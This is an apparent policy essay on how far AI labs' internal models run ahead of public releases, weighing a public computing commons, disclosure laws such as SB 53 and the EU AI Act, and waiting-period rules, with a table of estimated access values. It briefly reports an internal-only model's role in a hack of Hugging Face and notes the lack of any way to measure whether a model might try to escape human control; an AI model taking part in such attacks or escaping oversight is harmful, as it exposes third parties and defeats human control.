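In the US, the closest thing to this is the National AI Research Resource. A federal task force estimated in January 2023 that it would cost \$2.6 billion over six years, and the National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later. The estimate averages about \$433 million a year. At \$150,000 each, that would give around 2,900 people as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher used in August, with nothing left for training models or running other experiments. The full \$2.6 billion is about 0.3% of the \$895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on computing.

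A commons on that scale couldn't train models to rival the labs' best ones. It would have to buy access to public models or run open-weight ones, so the release lag would still hold its users back. Governments could spend far more and build a frontier model themselves, but they would then have to decide, as the labs do, whether to release it. If they published the weights and someone later found a dangerous use for the model, they couldn't withdraw them.

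The labs wouldn't need to evade a public computing commons, and they might benefit from it, because students would learn to run large experiments at public expense and become more attractive recruits. The commons would keep more of those students from leaving for the labs only if it offered steady funding and good jobs as well as chips.

### Disclosure of internal models

Rules that depend on public release can leave out internal models. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, California's SB 53 requires developers with more than \$500 million in yearly revenue to publish a report before releasing a frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations). The report must cover the model's catastrophic risks, its test results and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act will impose the same requirements from the start of 2027. Neither law requires this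 report for a model that is never released.

SB 53 partly addresses internal use. It requires large developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the public can't read these summaries, so they don't help outside researchers find out how far ahead a lab is.

European law may reach further. The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the authorities and evaluate the model. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume a model is exempt just because they only use it internally. Whether the Act covers such models became a pressing question after OpenAI reported that an internal-only research model had played the broadest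 confirmed role in the hack of Hugging Face.

The EU code of practice also covers evaluators' working conditions in more detail than most labs do. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluation tasks, along with computing power and engineering support. An evaluator could argue that proper support now includes using the lab's best model to run the tests. But the code does not cover mathematicians or economists who want the model for other research.

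METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that labs should evaluate models earlier, because internal use carries its own risks and even storing a powerful model is dangerous if someone might steal it. It also called for better whistleblower protections, since the public has few other ways to learn whether a lab is following its policies.

Anthropic has also proposed disclosure rules. According to The Decoder, they would require companies to publish a safety framework, describe their high-risk models, issue a risk report at least every six months, and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Anthropic's models are improving by about 28 points a year on the company's own index, so they could gain 14 points between reports. A model could enter internal use, help build its successor and become obsolete before the next report appeared.

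Longer reports wouldn't necessarily tell outsiders more. Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) quotes Amodei's admission that, despite hundreds of pages of documents, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Cotra adds that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

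The access gap is easier to report than the risk. A lab could state each month when any team first used a new model, how many staff can use it now, how it scores on a fixed set of tests, and when the public got a comparable one. Outsiders could then calculate the gap without waiting for a chart like Kaplan's. But rivals would also learn exactly how far behind they were, which might make them race harder. Publishing the figures after a short delay would reduce that risk but make them less useful to regulators.

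### Effects on the reason to join a lab

The earlier estimate of what access is worth lets us compare these proposals. Under the logarithmic assumption, access in June 2028 was worth about \$34,000 a year to a researcher whose public model was three months old. If uplift grows steadily over those months, a 14-day wait removes 14 of the 90 days' advantage, which reduces the value by about \$5,000, to roughly \$29,000.

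| Proposal | Value of access for someone improving AI models | Value of access for a mathematician |
|---|---|---|
| No change | \$34,000 | \$34,000 |
| 14-day wait | \$29,000 | \$34,000 |
| 60-day wait | \$11,000 | \$34,000 |
| Release before research use | Nothing, unless public versions refuse AI research | Lower, if labs release sooner |
| Parity for chosen outsiders | Nothing for those chosen, \$34,000 for the rest | The same |
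| Research commons | \$34,000, but less need for the lab's chips | The same |
| Disclosure | \$34,000 | \$34,000 |

The dollar amounts come from a projection and an invented preference, so only the comparisons between rows mean much. The amounts also assume a lab keeps its release date the same. If the lab responded to a 60-day wait by delaying public release another 60 days, outsiders would be no better off and the mathematician would have more reason to join.

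A release-first rule affects the most people, because it gives labs a reason to release sooner and doesn't require anyone to choose the recipients. Parity can do as much for the people it covers and could begin without a new law. Neither proposal would change the labs' higher pay, which was the larger attraction for the most sought-after researchers.

Disclosing unreleased models would barely change researchers' incentive to join a lab, and might strengthen it. GCHQ couldn't use a secret discovery to recruit mathematicians. But if a monthly notice showed that Anthropic's staff were using models four months ahead of the public's, every ambitious graduate student would see what they could use by joining. A waiting period or a release-first rule would still require some disclosure, because regulators can't enforce either on a model they don't know exists.
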